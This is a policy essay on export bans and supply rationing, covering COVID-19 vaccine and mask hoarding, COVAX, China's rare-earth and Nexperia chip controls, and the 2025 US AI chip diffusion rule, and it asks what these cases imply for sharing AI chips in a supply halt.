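During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments hoarded medical goods much as they had hoarded rice in 2008. In early 2020, they banned exports of masks and ventilators, even to close allies. When vaccines arrived, rich countries had already bought most of the early doses, and India, which was supposed to supply many poorer countries, stopped exporting. But some governments chose not to block vaccine exports, though they could have, partly because they needed ingredients from the countries a ban would have hurt.

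### Masks and ventilators

Asian governments restricted exports first. Taiwan quickly banned mask exports and South Korea followed, as Tong (2020) reported in *Countries race to limit, ban exports of masks, ventilators, other gear*. By 21 March 2020, Evenett (2020) had counted 46 export curbs on medical supplies by 54 governments for Global Trade Alert, a project that tracks trade barriers. A month later, 80 countries and customs territories had such curbs, according to WTO figures published by the World Economic Forum (2020). The WTO counted each European Union member separately, so a single EU rule added 27 to that total. WTO members were required to report their restrictions, but only 13 of the 72 members involved had done so.

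Some of the bans were between EU members, which are supposed to trade freely. In early March, France requisitioned masks and Germany banned exports of protective equipment, even to Italy, which had the worst outbreak in Europe. French officials also held up millions of masks, including some meant for Italy and Spain, at a Swedish company's warehouse in Lyon. The European Commission, the EU's executive, persuaded governments to relax these measures by replacing them with a rule that, from mid-March, exporters needed permission to send protective equipment out of the EU. This made it safer for members to let supplies move within the EU.

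In April the Trump administration asked 3M, an American manufacturer, to stop exporting medical-grade masks to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected that other countries would retaliate, which could leave the United States with fewer masks. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, pointed out that Canadian nurses worked in Detroit hospitals and that Canadian mills supplied pulp for American masks. Within days, 3M and the administration agreed that the company would import 166.5 million masks, mostly from its factory in China, and continue its exports.

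Masks are easy to make, much easier than vaccines, so the mask shortage ended sooner than it might have. China raised production from about 20 million masks a day to more than 100 million by the end of February 2020, as makers of cars, clothes and electronics opened mask lines.

### Who bought the first vaccines

A vaccine company normally waits for the results of its final clinical trial before building factories, because most vaccines fail. In 2020 rich governments paid companies to build without waiting. They signed advance purchase agreements, promising to buy doses if the vaccine worked and often covering some of the manufacturing costs even if it didn't. Five months before regulators approved Pfizer's vaccine, for example, the US government agreed to pay the company $1.95 billion for 100 million doses.

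These agreements also gave the buyers the first doses. By mid-November 2020, before any Western vaccine was approved, countries with 14 per cent of the world's population had reserved 51 per cent of the doses that companies had sold in advance, according to a count by Anthony So and Joshua Woo of Johns Hopkins University. Canada had contracts and options for more than 400 million doses, roughly ten for each Canadian. It had reason to order extra because nobody knew which vaccines would work. But when several did, Canada had claims on far more doses than it could use, while other countries had none.

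The purchases probably increased the total supply, since without them companies would have built factories later. The harm came from the order in which doses were delivered. A government could have paid for early capacity and accepted a smaller share of the first doses, but few were willing to explain that to their voters.

### US priority orders and Indian factories

The US government attached DPA priority ratings to its vaccine contracts. The trade economist Bown (2022) explains how these ratings affected suppliers in *COVID-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*. A vaccine maker with a rated contract had to pass the rating on when it ordered filters or the plastic bags that line its tanks, which put its order ahead of unrated ones, including those from abroad. The supplier could not charge more for a rated order, so it had less reason to expand. All the vaccine contracts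 had the same rating, so officials had to decide which order came first when two American vaccine makers needed the same filters.

The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, depended on some of these supplies. Its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, complained in March 2021 that American policy was blocking bags and filters needed for the Novavax vaccine, according to Marketplace's *Indian drugmaker says U.S. is hoarding vaccine ingredients* (2021). In April he publicly asked President Biden to lift the "embargo", and the Carnegie Endowment described the company as "hamstrung". An unnamed source told the Reuters journalists Martell and Rocha that Serum's output of the Novavax vaccine would fall by more than half without American materials.

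There was no embargo, although many people abroad believed there was. Bown and Bollyky (2021) describe this belief as an unintended result of the priority orders, and quote French President Macron calling on Washington to end "export bans". Bown told FreightWaves that the real problem was a worldwide shortage of supplies, and that American shipments to Serum had been rising for months. Rising shipments do not prove that the orders were harmless, because Serum was expanding and may have needed far more than it got. Bown acknowledged that nobody knew which orders suppliers had delayed, so any waiting customer could blame the DPA.

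In late April 2021, Washington offered India filters for making its version of the AstraZeneca vaccine, and by early June it had removed the ratings from contracts for three vaccines, including Novavax's. Poonawalla's complaints had helped, but so had the fact that by the end of April the United States had more than 250 million doses and was running out of people eager to take them.

### The EU's export permits and India's halt

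In January 2021 AstraZeneca told the EU it would deliver less than half the doses planned for the first quarter. European officials were furious, particularly because Britain was still receiving the same vaccine. At the end of the month the EU began requiring companies with which it had advance purchase contracts for vaccines to get permission before exporting doses, though it exempted shipments to most poor countries. In March Italy used this rule to block the export of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia, which had very few infections at the time.

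That was apparently the only shipment the EU refused. By October, EU factories had exported more than a billion doses, far more than American factories had. The scheme served mainly to warn AstraZeneca and Britain.

India's restrictions did much more damage. The country had been giving away and selling vaccines abroad, but in March 2021 infections surged and it largely stopped exports without formally announcing a ban. By early May it was recording about 400,000 new cases a day. Probably no government could have continued exporting vaccines in those weeks. But India did not allow large exports again until the autumn, and much of the world had no other supplier.

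### What happened to COVAX

COVAX was the international scheme meant to prevent this kind of scramble. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran it with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine research. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer countries. By ordering several vaccines for everyone at once, COVAX would get lower prices and reduce each country's risk of relying on a vaccine that failed. It planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to vaccinate the most vulnerable 20 per cent of each country's population.

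COVAX delivered a little over 900 million doses by that date, less than half its goal. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) attributes the missed targets to shortfalls in vaccine supply. The shortfalls had several causes. Rich countries joined COVAX but also bought directly from manufacturers, which left it competing with its own members. Donors' money arrived slowly, so COVAX signed its contracts later and had to wait longer for doses. It also relied heavily on Serum, which made both vaccines at the centre of its plan. India's export halt stopped one of them. Manufacturing problems delayed the other, from Novavax, which did not receive WHO approval until December.

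Donations filled part of the gap in the second half of the year, when rich countries had doses to spare. But many arrived at short notice and close to their expiry date, so health services struggled to use them.

### What wider sharing could have changed

Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated how many people died because vaccines were distributed unequally. They modelled the spread of the virus in 152 countries, fitted the model to estimates of infections and deaths, and then changed which countries received the vaccines while keeping the total number of doses the same. If every country had received doses in proportion to its unvaccinated population from the start of 2021, about 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of the year. Deaths would have fallen by 39 per cent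 in low-income countries but risen by 22 per cent in high-income ones.

Rich countries could have avoided much of that rise by keeping restrictions such as social distancing for longer. In that version of the model, global deaths fall from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people, or roughly 3.6 million fewer deaths. The main weakness of both estimates is the assumption that poorer countries could have delivered the extra doses and that people would have accepted them. The model also bases the timing of new variants on the number of past infections, so sharing doses can delay the Delta variant, but a real variant can appear early by chance.

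*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models twenty poorer countries and finds that earlier access to vaccines would have prevented between 6 and 50 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths, even without more doses.

In January 2021 a study for the International Chamber of Commerce estimated the economic cost of unequal vaccination. The economists Cem Çakmaklı, Selva Demiralp, Şebnem Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues combined a model of infections with data on trade between 65 countries in 35 industries. An outbreak in a poor country keeps workers at home and reduces spending, so companies in rich countries lose both suppliers and customers. In the worst case, with rich countries fully vaccinated and poor ones largely without vaccines, the world would lose up to $9.2 trillion, and rich countries would bear up to 49 per cent of the loss. The international effort to supply vaccines, tests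 and treatments had a funding gap of about $27 billion at the time.

That comparison made a strong case for donating, but the $9.2 trillion is a forecast for an extreme scenario and depends heavily on how much unvaccinated people would cut their work and spending. In the scenario the economists considered most likely, with poorer countries vaccinating half their people by the end of the year, the forecast loss was between $1.8 trillion and $3.8 trillion. World trade in goods grew by nearly 10 per cent in 2021. It might have grown more with wider vaccination, but many unvaccinated countries clearly kept producing and buying.

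Sharing vaccines was also less certain to protect the giver's health than campaigners often claimed. Moore and colleagues conclude that sharing would have benefited everyone in the long term, but by their own figures more people would have died in rich countries unless those countries kept restrictions. *Optimal COVID-19 Vaccine Sharing Between Two Nations* finds that a vaccine-producing country would minimise its own deaths by reducing travel and keeping every dose until it had vaccinated everyone. Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all*, are more optimistic about the giver's gains. The best time to share was probably after a country had vaccinated its old and vulnerable people, when another dose would save more lives abroad than at home.

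### Why some producers held back

Vaccine production relied on suppliers in many countries, which gave governments a reason not to block exports. Pfizer's European factories needed lipids, the fats that protect the vaccine's genetic material, and an important supplier was in Yorkshire. In March 2021 the EU considered blocking vaccine exports to Britain. Pfizer reportedly warned officials that Britain could respond by blocking lipid exports, which would have reduced Europe's own vaccine supply. The EU tightened its export rules that month so that officials would consider whether a destination restricted its own exports of vaccines or raw materials, but it never blocked Pfizer's shipments to Britain.

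The EU also held back because several member states worried about its reputation as a place to do business, and because its supply improved from April. Still, Pfizer's warning matches what 3M had told the Trump administration a year earlier, and both the EU and the administration decided not to cut off a neighbour.

Mutual dependence only protects countries that have something to withhold. African countries waiting for Indian vaccines made nothing that Serum needed. The United States made things Serum needed, but it was not relying on Indian vaccines, so it had little reason to threaten India over the halt. The restraint therefore worked best among producers and did very little for the countries COVAX was meant to help.

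### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025 WHO members adopted a treaty meant to prevent a repeat. Under it, participating manufacturers would sign contracts promising WHO rapid access to about 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them in a pandemic (WHO, 2025). They would donate at least half of that share and sell WHO the rest at affordable prices. Signing contracts in advance would avoid one of COVAX's problems, having to join the queue after rich countries.

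The treaty is much weaker on export bans. Governments "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade restrictions targeted and temporary, and "should avoid" stockpiling far more than they need. So a government could still stop a factory from delivering WHO's 20 per cent, much as India stopped Serum's deliveries to COVAX.

By late 2026 the treaty was still not in force. Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) explains that members had left the details of the 20 per cent system to an annex, which they must adopt before countries can begin to ratify the treaty. In the main dispute, described in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), poorer countries want companies to accept binding terms before using data on a new virus, because they fear that companies will ignore them after getting a vaccine. Richer countries accept the 20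 per cent but think such terms would slow research. The United States has left WHO and is making its own deals, offering health aid in exchange for data.

Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports significant progress in the ninth round of talks, which ended on 13 November without a finished annex. Negotiators planned three more rounds and hoped to finish by May 2027, more than five years after COVAX missed its target.

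### Whether governments would share chips

Governments have less reason to share chips than vaccines. Vaccinating people abroad makes them less likely to infect others, while sending chips to a rival may help it train a better model. Even an ally's lab might compete with American ones. Countries also reach a point where they have enough vaccine, which is why rich countries began donating doses in 2021. Frontier labs can always use more chips, so a government that waits for a surplus before sharing might never share any.

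A fifth of the world's new AI chips would also be worth far more to a rival than a fifth of its vaccines. If the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold in a year, a pool on WHO's terms would receive 6.4 million, more than three times what all of China had at the end of 2025. Any American administration would probably refuse to let an international body allocate that much compute. A smaller pool for allied countries or scientific research seems more realistic. It could lend computing time instead of chips, so the owners could cut off users they no longer trusted. But many borrowers would still want their own chips, because they would know they could be cut off.

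Chip production is also much harder to expand than vaccine production was. In 2020 there were almost no COVID-19 vaccines. By the end of 2021, Bown reports, European factories had made more than 2.5 billion doses, Indian factories 1.6 billion and American factories 1 billion, partly because companies converted existing factories. Nobody can convert a car plant into an advanced fab. An export ban on vaccines did most of its harm within about a year, but a ban on chips could last much longer, which would give the target country more time to retaliate.

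Advance purchases could still help if governments agreed to them before a crisis, since the extra factories would take several years to open. A promise to buy the output would make memory makers less afraid of a glut, much as similar promises reduced the risk for vaccine makers. As with vaccines, the governments that paid would probably insist on the first deliveries.

Priority orders would cause much the same trouble as in 2021. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that fabs in Taiwan and South Korea need. If Washington gave American fabs priority, TSMC and SK Hynix could wait longer for their machines, and their governments might interpret the delay as an embargo even if Washington had not intended one. The United States would also be delaying the factories that make most of its own chips. If Washington published which orders it had moved forward and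 by how much, exaggerated complaints would at least be easier to check.

This mutual dependence should discourage export bans between the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, the home of ASML. The deterrent would be weaker in a supply halt, when Taiwan might have no chips to withhold. Withholding machines or spare parts in retaliation might also take months to reduce chip output, whereas a lack of lipids could have stopped vaccine production within weeks. A government might risk a ban if it expected the crisis to end before the retaliation took effect.

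## Rare earths and Nexperia: supply used as leverage

In the rice and vaccine crises, most governments that stopped exports were trying to keep supplies for their own people. A government can also stop exports to make a foreign buyer change its policy. China has done this with rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need in small amounts for magnets, glass and electronics. In October 2025 China also blocked exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, and car plants began to run short of parts that cost a few cents each.

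### How one measure can protect and coerce

An export ban meant to protect domestic users can look the same on paper as a control meant to coerce a foreign buyer, but they would end under different conditions. A government should lift a protective ban when its own users have enough, whatever foreigners do, while it lifts a coercive control when the buyer gives way.

A single export cut can help industry at home and put pressure on other countries. Suppose a country produces 100 tonnes of a metal, uses 60 and exports 40. If it halves its exports, its own manufacturers have 80 tonnes available and pay less, while foreign buyers compete for 20 tonnes and pay more. The officials who allocate those 20 tonnes can also favour friendly countries. They can truthfully say that the cut helps industry at home, so a country that gets nothing will struggle to prove that it is being pressured. Export licences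 make pressure even harder to prove, because officials can leave an application unanswered without refusing it.

### China's rare-earth quotas in 2010

In July 2010 China, which then mined about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths, cut its export quota, bringing the year's total to 40 per cent below that of 2009. Officials said they were conserving the deposits and reducing pollution, which was serious around the mines. But the quota also made rare earths much cheaper inside China than outside, which gave foreign manufacturers a reason to move their factories there.

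On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese customs officials had stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan. Beijing denied any embargo. Amy King and Shiro Armstrong of the Australian National University argued in 2013 that Japanese import figures showed no uniform fall and that China had cut its export quota well before the collision. A short or patchy halt could still have occurred without showing clearly in monthly figures. Japan released the captain on 24 September, but China had also detained four Japanese citizens and broken off official talks, so the reported halt may not have been what led to his release.

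Rare earth prices rose sharply. Cerium oxide, used to polish glass, went from less than $5 a kilogram in 2009 to more than $100 in 2011. Prices then fell most of the way back. The political scientist Eugene Gholz explained why in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations. Companies in California and Australia were already preparing to open mines before the crisis. Chinese exporters smuggled rare earths or sold them as lightly processed alloys that the quota did not cover. Users also found they needed less. Some oil refiners did without rare earths in their catalysts, and magnet makers used less of the scarcest metals. Gholz concluded that China's leverage had faded before China could gain much from it.

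The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the WTO about the quotas in March 2012 and won a final ruling in August 2014. China had defended the quotas as conservation, but the judges found that the quotas served its industrial policy. China abolished them in January 2015, more than three years after prices peaked, so buyers got relief from substitution much sooner than from the ruling.

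But substitution did not last. When prices fell, the new mines had to compete with cheap Chinese metal, and Molycorp, the Californian company, went bankrupt in 2015. Its Australian rival, Lynas, survived partly because Japan had lent it money to secure a supplier outside China. In 2024 China still mined 69.2 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Hungarian foreign-policy institute HIIA. China's share of processing was even larger.

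### The controls of 2025

China used minerals as leverage much more effectively in 2025. It had already banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls. When President Trump announced very high tariffs on 2 April 2025, China responded by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The requirement applied to exports to every country, so it also hurt carmakers in Europe, Japan and India.

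CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes what happened next as an escalatory spiral. In mid-May Washington published guidance against using Huawei's AI chips. According to the paper, China stopped rare-earth exports entirely, which is probably an overstatement, since Chinese customs still recorded about a quarter of the previous May's magnet exports. The Trump administration then sent companies letters halting some exports to China, including chip-design software and jet-engine parts. Talks in June reversed much of this.

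The dispute resumed on 29 September, when the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule. As Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains, the rule extended American export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign firm at least half owned by them. On 9 October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing more than 0.1 per cent of controlled Chinese material, even from one foreign country to another. Chinese officials would also have reviewed exports of rare earths for the most advanced chips case by case. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had "pointed a bazooka" at the free world's supply chains. Both governments, however, were claiming control over trade between other countries.

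Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and lowered its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent. China suspended the October controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. It kept the April licences for the seven rare earths, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025).

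*Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, describes Chinese mineral controls as a coercive tool for winning concessions in trade talks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the strategy worked. The tariff cut supports that view, although Washington had another reason to lower tariffs, which were raising American prices.

The outcome differed from 2010 partly because China got its concessions within seven months, before anyone could open a mine. China was also withholding goods that were harder to replace. Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* points out that China dominates the manufacture of intermediate products such as magnets, so a country with its own ore may still have to buy from China. Gholz's finding still looks right over several years, but a car plant would struggle to wait that long.

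### When the suspensions fell due

The main suspensions were due to expire on 10 November 2026, and the gallium suspension on 27 November. In late September the two governments agreed to extend the truce by two months. On 9 November Washington postponed the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, and Beijing announced the same date for its October controls.

A week later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off new technology restrictions as long as Chinese minerals kept arriving. American officials were already complaining that magnets were arriving too slowly. China could then have retaliated by letting the ban on gallium return automatically on 28 November.

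Instead, on 24 November China extended that suspension to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Licensing and a separate ban on exports for American military use remained in force. The next day Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on Chinese goods. Beijing's restraint after the chip rule suggests it valued the truce, though Beijing gave up very little by waiting two more months.

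### Nexperia, step by step

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, that control electric current in cars, appliances and industrial machines. It was once part of the Dutch company Philips, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018. Before the dispute, Nexperia made most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, then sent them to Asia to be cut into chips, packaged and tested. About 70 per cent of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

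On 30 September 2025, the day after the Affiliates Rule came out, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year. The minister could also block or reverse company decisions, although normal production could continue. Karremans accused Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving money, technology and production assets to a foreign company.

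Some of Nexperia's own directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that deals with company disputes. After a closed hearing on 1 October, the court suspended Zhang. It also put all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a trustee.

China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting some finished chips. The dispute became public on 12 October, when the Dutch government announced its order. The Chinese unit then began to act independently of its headquarters. In late October the headquarters stopped sending the unit wafers and said the unit had not paid for earlier ones. This was about three weeks after the export ban, though Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers* (2026) says the wafer shipments stopped before the ban.

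Plants in Germany and Central Europe ran short of chips within days, and some lines slowed or paused, according to SOAS China Institute's *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (2025). Honda temporarily stopped production at several factories. After the meeting in Busan, China agreed to let exports resume, and in early November it exempted chips for civilian use. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order and called China's measures "a show of goodwill" in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, reports that chips were reaching key customers again by late November, but that the Dutch government could still reinstate the order.

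The company stayed divided. The Star's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia, upholds previous decisions* (2026) reports that on 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into mismanagement and upheld Zhang's suspension. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia's interim leaders in China for 8 billion yuan. Nexperia in turn sought $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of building a rival supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). Wingtech denied the accusation. On 1 December Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) put the damage to the company's 2025 accounts at more than half a year's revenue.

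### Why cheap chips can stop a car plant

A car needs hundreds of these simple chips. Suppose a $30,000 car uses 500 from Nexperia at four cents each, or $20 in all. A plant that builds 1,000 of these cars a day then needs $20,000 worth of Nexperia chips to make $30 million worth of cars. The carmaker would gladly pay ten times the normal price, but paying more would not get the chips out if they are stuck in Dongguan.

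Other companies make similar parts, but they may not have spare capacity. Carmakers also usually need months to test a new part for heat, vibration and long-term wear before they use it in a vehicle. Many carmakers had kept small stocks because parts this cheap had rarely caused trouble. Using the same invented figures, a year's supply for the plant would cost about $5 million, less than the value of one morning's production.

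AI data centres have a similar weakness. In May 2026 Nexperia hired an American factory to make a new range of power transistors, and Evertiq's *Nexperia secures US manufacturing partner for power MOSFETs* (2026) lists AI servers among their uses. A server full of Nvidia chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars but cannot run without parts like these. Unlike AI chips, these parts would be cheap and easy to stockpile.

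### Why each side called its own step defensive

| Date | Who acted | What they restricted | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | United States | Exports to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Closing a loophole |
| 30 September | Netherlands | Changes at Nexperia | Keeping chips available in an emergency |
| 4 October | China | Finished Nexperia chips | Improper Dutch interference |
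| 9 October | China | Rare earths and goods containing them | National security |
| Late October | Nexperia's headquarters | Wafers for the Chinese unit | Unpaid bills |

Each of these reasons is plausible. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the order was not aimed at any other country. But IO+'s *NRC reconstruction*, which summarizes a Dutch newspaper's investigation, explains that to Beijing the order looked like coordinated action under American pressure. Court papers gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion, because they showed that American officials had told Dutch diplomats in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to escape the Affiliates Rule.

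The Dutch government also said, correctly, that it had not made the decision to suspend Zhang. But in a December letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), Karremans confirmed that the state had joined the court case and supported the directors' requests. The judges said that his order played no role in their ruling. The two procedures were legally separate, but they were a day apart and had the same target, so a Chinese official could easily have seen them as one operation.

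Neither government could respond with the same kind of measure the other had used. China could not overturn a Dutch court ruling, but it controlled the ports through which the finished chips left. Nexperia's headquarters had no power to reopen those ports, so its leverage was its wafers. When one country matches another's 10 per cent tariff, both can see that the response is proportionate. No one can say how many finished chips are a fair response to the suspension of a chief executive, so each side can believe it has shown restraint while the other feels attacked. The damage also spreads to companies such as Honda, which had no part in the argument over who should run Nexperia.

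Retaliation at different points in the supply chain is also hard to undo. China lifted its ban for civilian chips and Karremans suspended his order, but the company itself had decided to stop the wafers. That stoppage was still in place in April 2026, according to The Standard's *Nexperia's China unit nears fully local production of chips* (2026).

*When the chips are down*, a policy brief from the European think tank ECFR, warned that the Dutch intervention could cause the shortage it was supposed to prevent, and in the short run it did. Karremans might reply that without the intervention, Europe would have lost the technology more slowly but permanently. The court's investigation may show how much Zhang had actually moved, but not whether a quieter approach would have stopped him.

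### Whether dependence contained the disputes

Mutual dependence limited the immediate damage. The Netherlands suspended its order after seven weeks, China allowed the chips to be exported, and the larger truce held through both the American chip rule and two rounds of deadlines. Neither government could have kept up the dispute for long without hurting its own manufacturers.

But both sides have used the time to depend less on each other. The Chinese unit replaced its European wafers with Chinese ones. In April 2026 a source close to the unit said that its Dongguan plant was running at 60 to 70 per cent of capacity. By August the unit's top executive was claiming mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers (Zhang, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, in the state-run China Daily). Nexperia's headquarters invested in factories outside China. Its interim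 chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November that the company had gained business from customers who wanted a supply chain independent of China, although he thought the two halves might still reunite (interview reported in TechNode, 2026, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*).

Gholz is right that substitution is good for the buyer, but a government that has found other suppliers also has less to lose from the next dispute. If China attempted the same ban in 2028, it might have little effect on Europe, and a Dutch minister might then be more willing to seize another Chinese-owned company. The disputes therefore look more postponed than settled, as does the one between Washington and Beijing, whose truce suspended the controls on both sides without repealing them.

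### What a supply halt would do to this restraint

Fear of retaliation kept some vaccine exports moving, but a halt in chip supply would weaken that fear. Suppose, using invented figures, that China could win concessions worth 10 points by banning rare-earth exports again, but would lose 12 points in chips and computing power and 4 in other goods when America retaliated. The ban would leave China 6 points worse off, so it would hold back. If a halt in Taiwan had already stopped the supply of new chips, and those chips made up 9 of the 12 points, China would have only 7 points left to lose from retaliation. The ban would then leave it 3 points better off. Any halt that removed most of what Washington could threaten to withhold could change incentives in the same way.

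The remaining 3 points in the example represent chips that are already running. The Institute for Progress had forecast that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced compute from foreign data centres by the end of 2027. During a halt, Washington could still threaten to end that access. But the November 2026 rule has already ended part of it, so Washington can no longer use that part as a threat. Chinese companies can still rent from data centres in the United States, which leaves Washington some leverage for a crisis.

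China would lose some leverage too, since withholding gallium does little to a fab that is not running. It would regain leverage when the fabs were ready to restart or other countries began building replacements, because chipmakers would need Chinese materials for the chips and Chinese magnets for the machines. The United States would still need rare earths for weapons, perhaps urgently.

How far restraint broke down would depend on what caused the halt. After an earthquake in Taiwan, China would still want to sell goods to America and Europe and buy aircraft parts and food, so it would have plenty to lose from a rare-earth ban. A blockade or a war would probably have stopped much of that trade already, leaving it less to lose.

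## Country quotas for AI chips, and rationing among allies

In a supply halt, the United States would have to decide how many of the remaining chips its allies could have. It has capped how many AI chips most countries could buy once, in the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. Officials never enforced the rule, and they had designed it to keep chips away from China and tie other countries to American technology, not to share out a scarce supply. The better precedents for sharing are the oil system that Western governments agreed on in 1974 and the boards that divided metals among allies in 1942 and 1951.

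### How the diffusion rule worked

The Biden administration published the rule a week before it left office. Companies in the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries stayed almost completely barred, as did Macau. Every other country, including India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, went into a middle group with a cap on purchases.

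The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country for 2025 through 2027 combined. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The cap therefore allowed about 50,000 H100s per country, which matches the figure in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It allowed only about 22,000 of the newer B200s, which each have a TPP of roughly 36,000.

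There were several ways around the cap. A buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count toward the cap. A government could double its country's cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's. A company from the middle group could apply for trusted status, which required strict security checks, and get its own limit in each country where it qualified. That limit started at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose to 320,000 in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that officials set these limits to lag about 12 months behind the cluster size they expected the most advanced models to need.

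Trusted cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies got the most generous terms. They could put up to 7 per cent of their total computing power in any one country in the middle group, as long as no more than 25 per cent was outside the United States and the 18 allies. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

### Poland's cap as an example

Poland was in the middle group. Suppose a Polish university had bought 1,500 H100s, a telecoms company 20,000 H100s and a state computing centre 10,000 B200s. The university's chips would not have counted towards the national cap. The telecoms company would have used 316 million TPP of the cap and the computing centre 360 million, leaving 114 million. The next buyer could have bought about 7,200 H100s, or 3,200 B200s, before officials began refusing licences.

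If the telecoms company had then won trusted status, its chips would have counted against its own limit instead of the national cap, freeing 316 million TPP for other Polish buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives a similar example. The rule limited how many chips Polish companies could own much more than how many they could use, because they could also have rented chips from an American cloud provider. A provider with a million H100-equivalents could have placed 70,000 of them in Poland, more than the national cap.

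This was partly the intention. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential that "the world’s AI runs on American rails". The Carnegie Endowment saw trusted status as an incentive for foreign companies to adopt American AI standards.

### Who objected

Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness. Nvidia and other American technology companies warned that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. This was unlikely in the short run because Huawei could not make enough chips even for China. The warning was more convincing in the long run, since a country that builds its data centres and software around Huawei's chips might not switch back.

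The European Commission complained that the rule divided the EU's single market. A German company could have bought any number of chips but would have needed American permission to move many of them to a Polish subsidiary, even though EU law lets goods cross that border freely. The Commission argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish officials were especially annoyed because Poland hosts thousands of American troops and spends heavily on American weapons. Washington had little evidence that chips were leaking from Poland to China, but it had reason to be cautious about countries whose export controls it had not checked.

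On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The withdrawal left Chinese companies a way to get chips outside China, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026), and officials were still trying to block it a year later.

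### What replaced the caps

The administration began negotiating with countries one at a time. In May 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that would reportedly let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The old cap had allowed no more than a tenth of that number over three years. Most of the chips were for American companies' data centres in the UAE, and the Emiratis promised to invest in data centres in the United States. The Commerce Department approved far fewer chips at first. In November it allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. A full purchase by either company would still have exceeded the old cap for its entire country.

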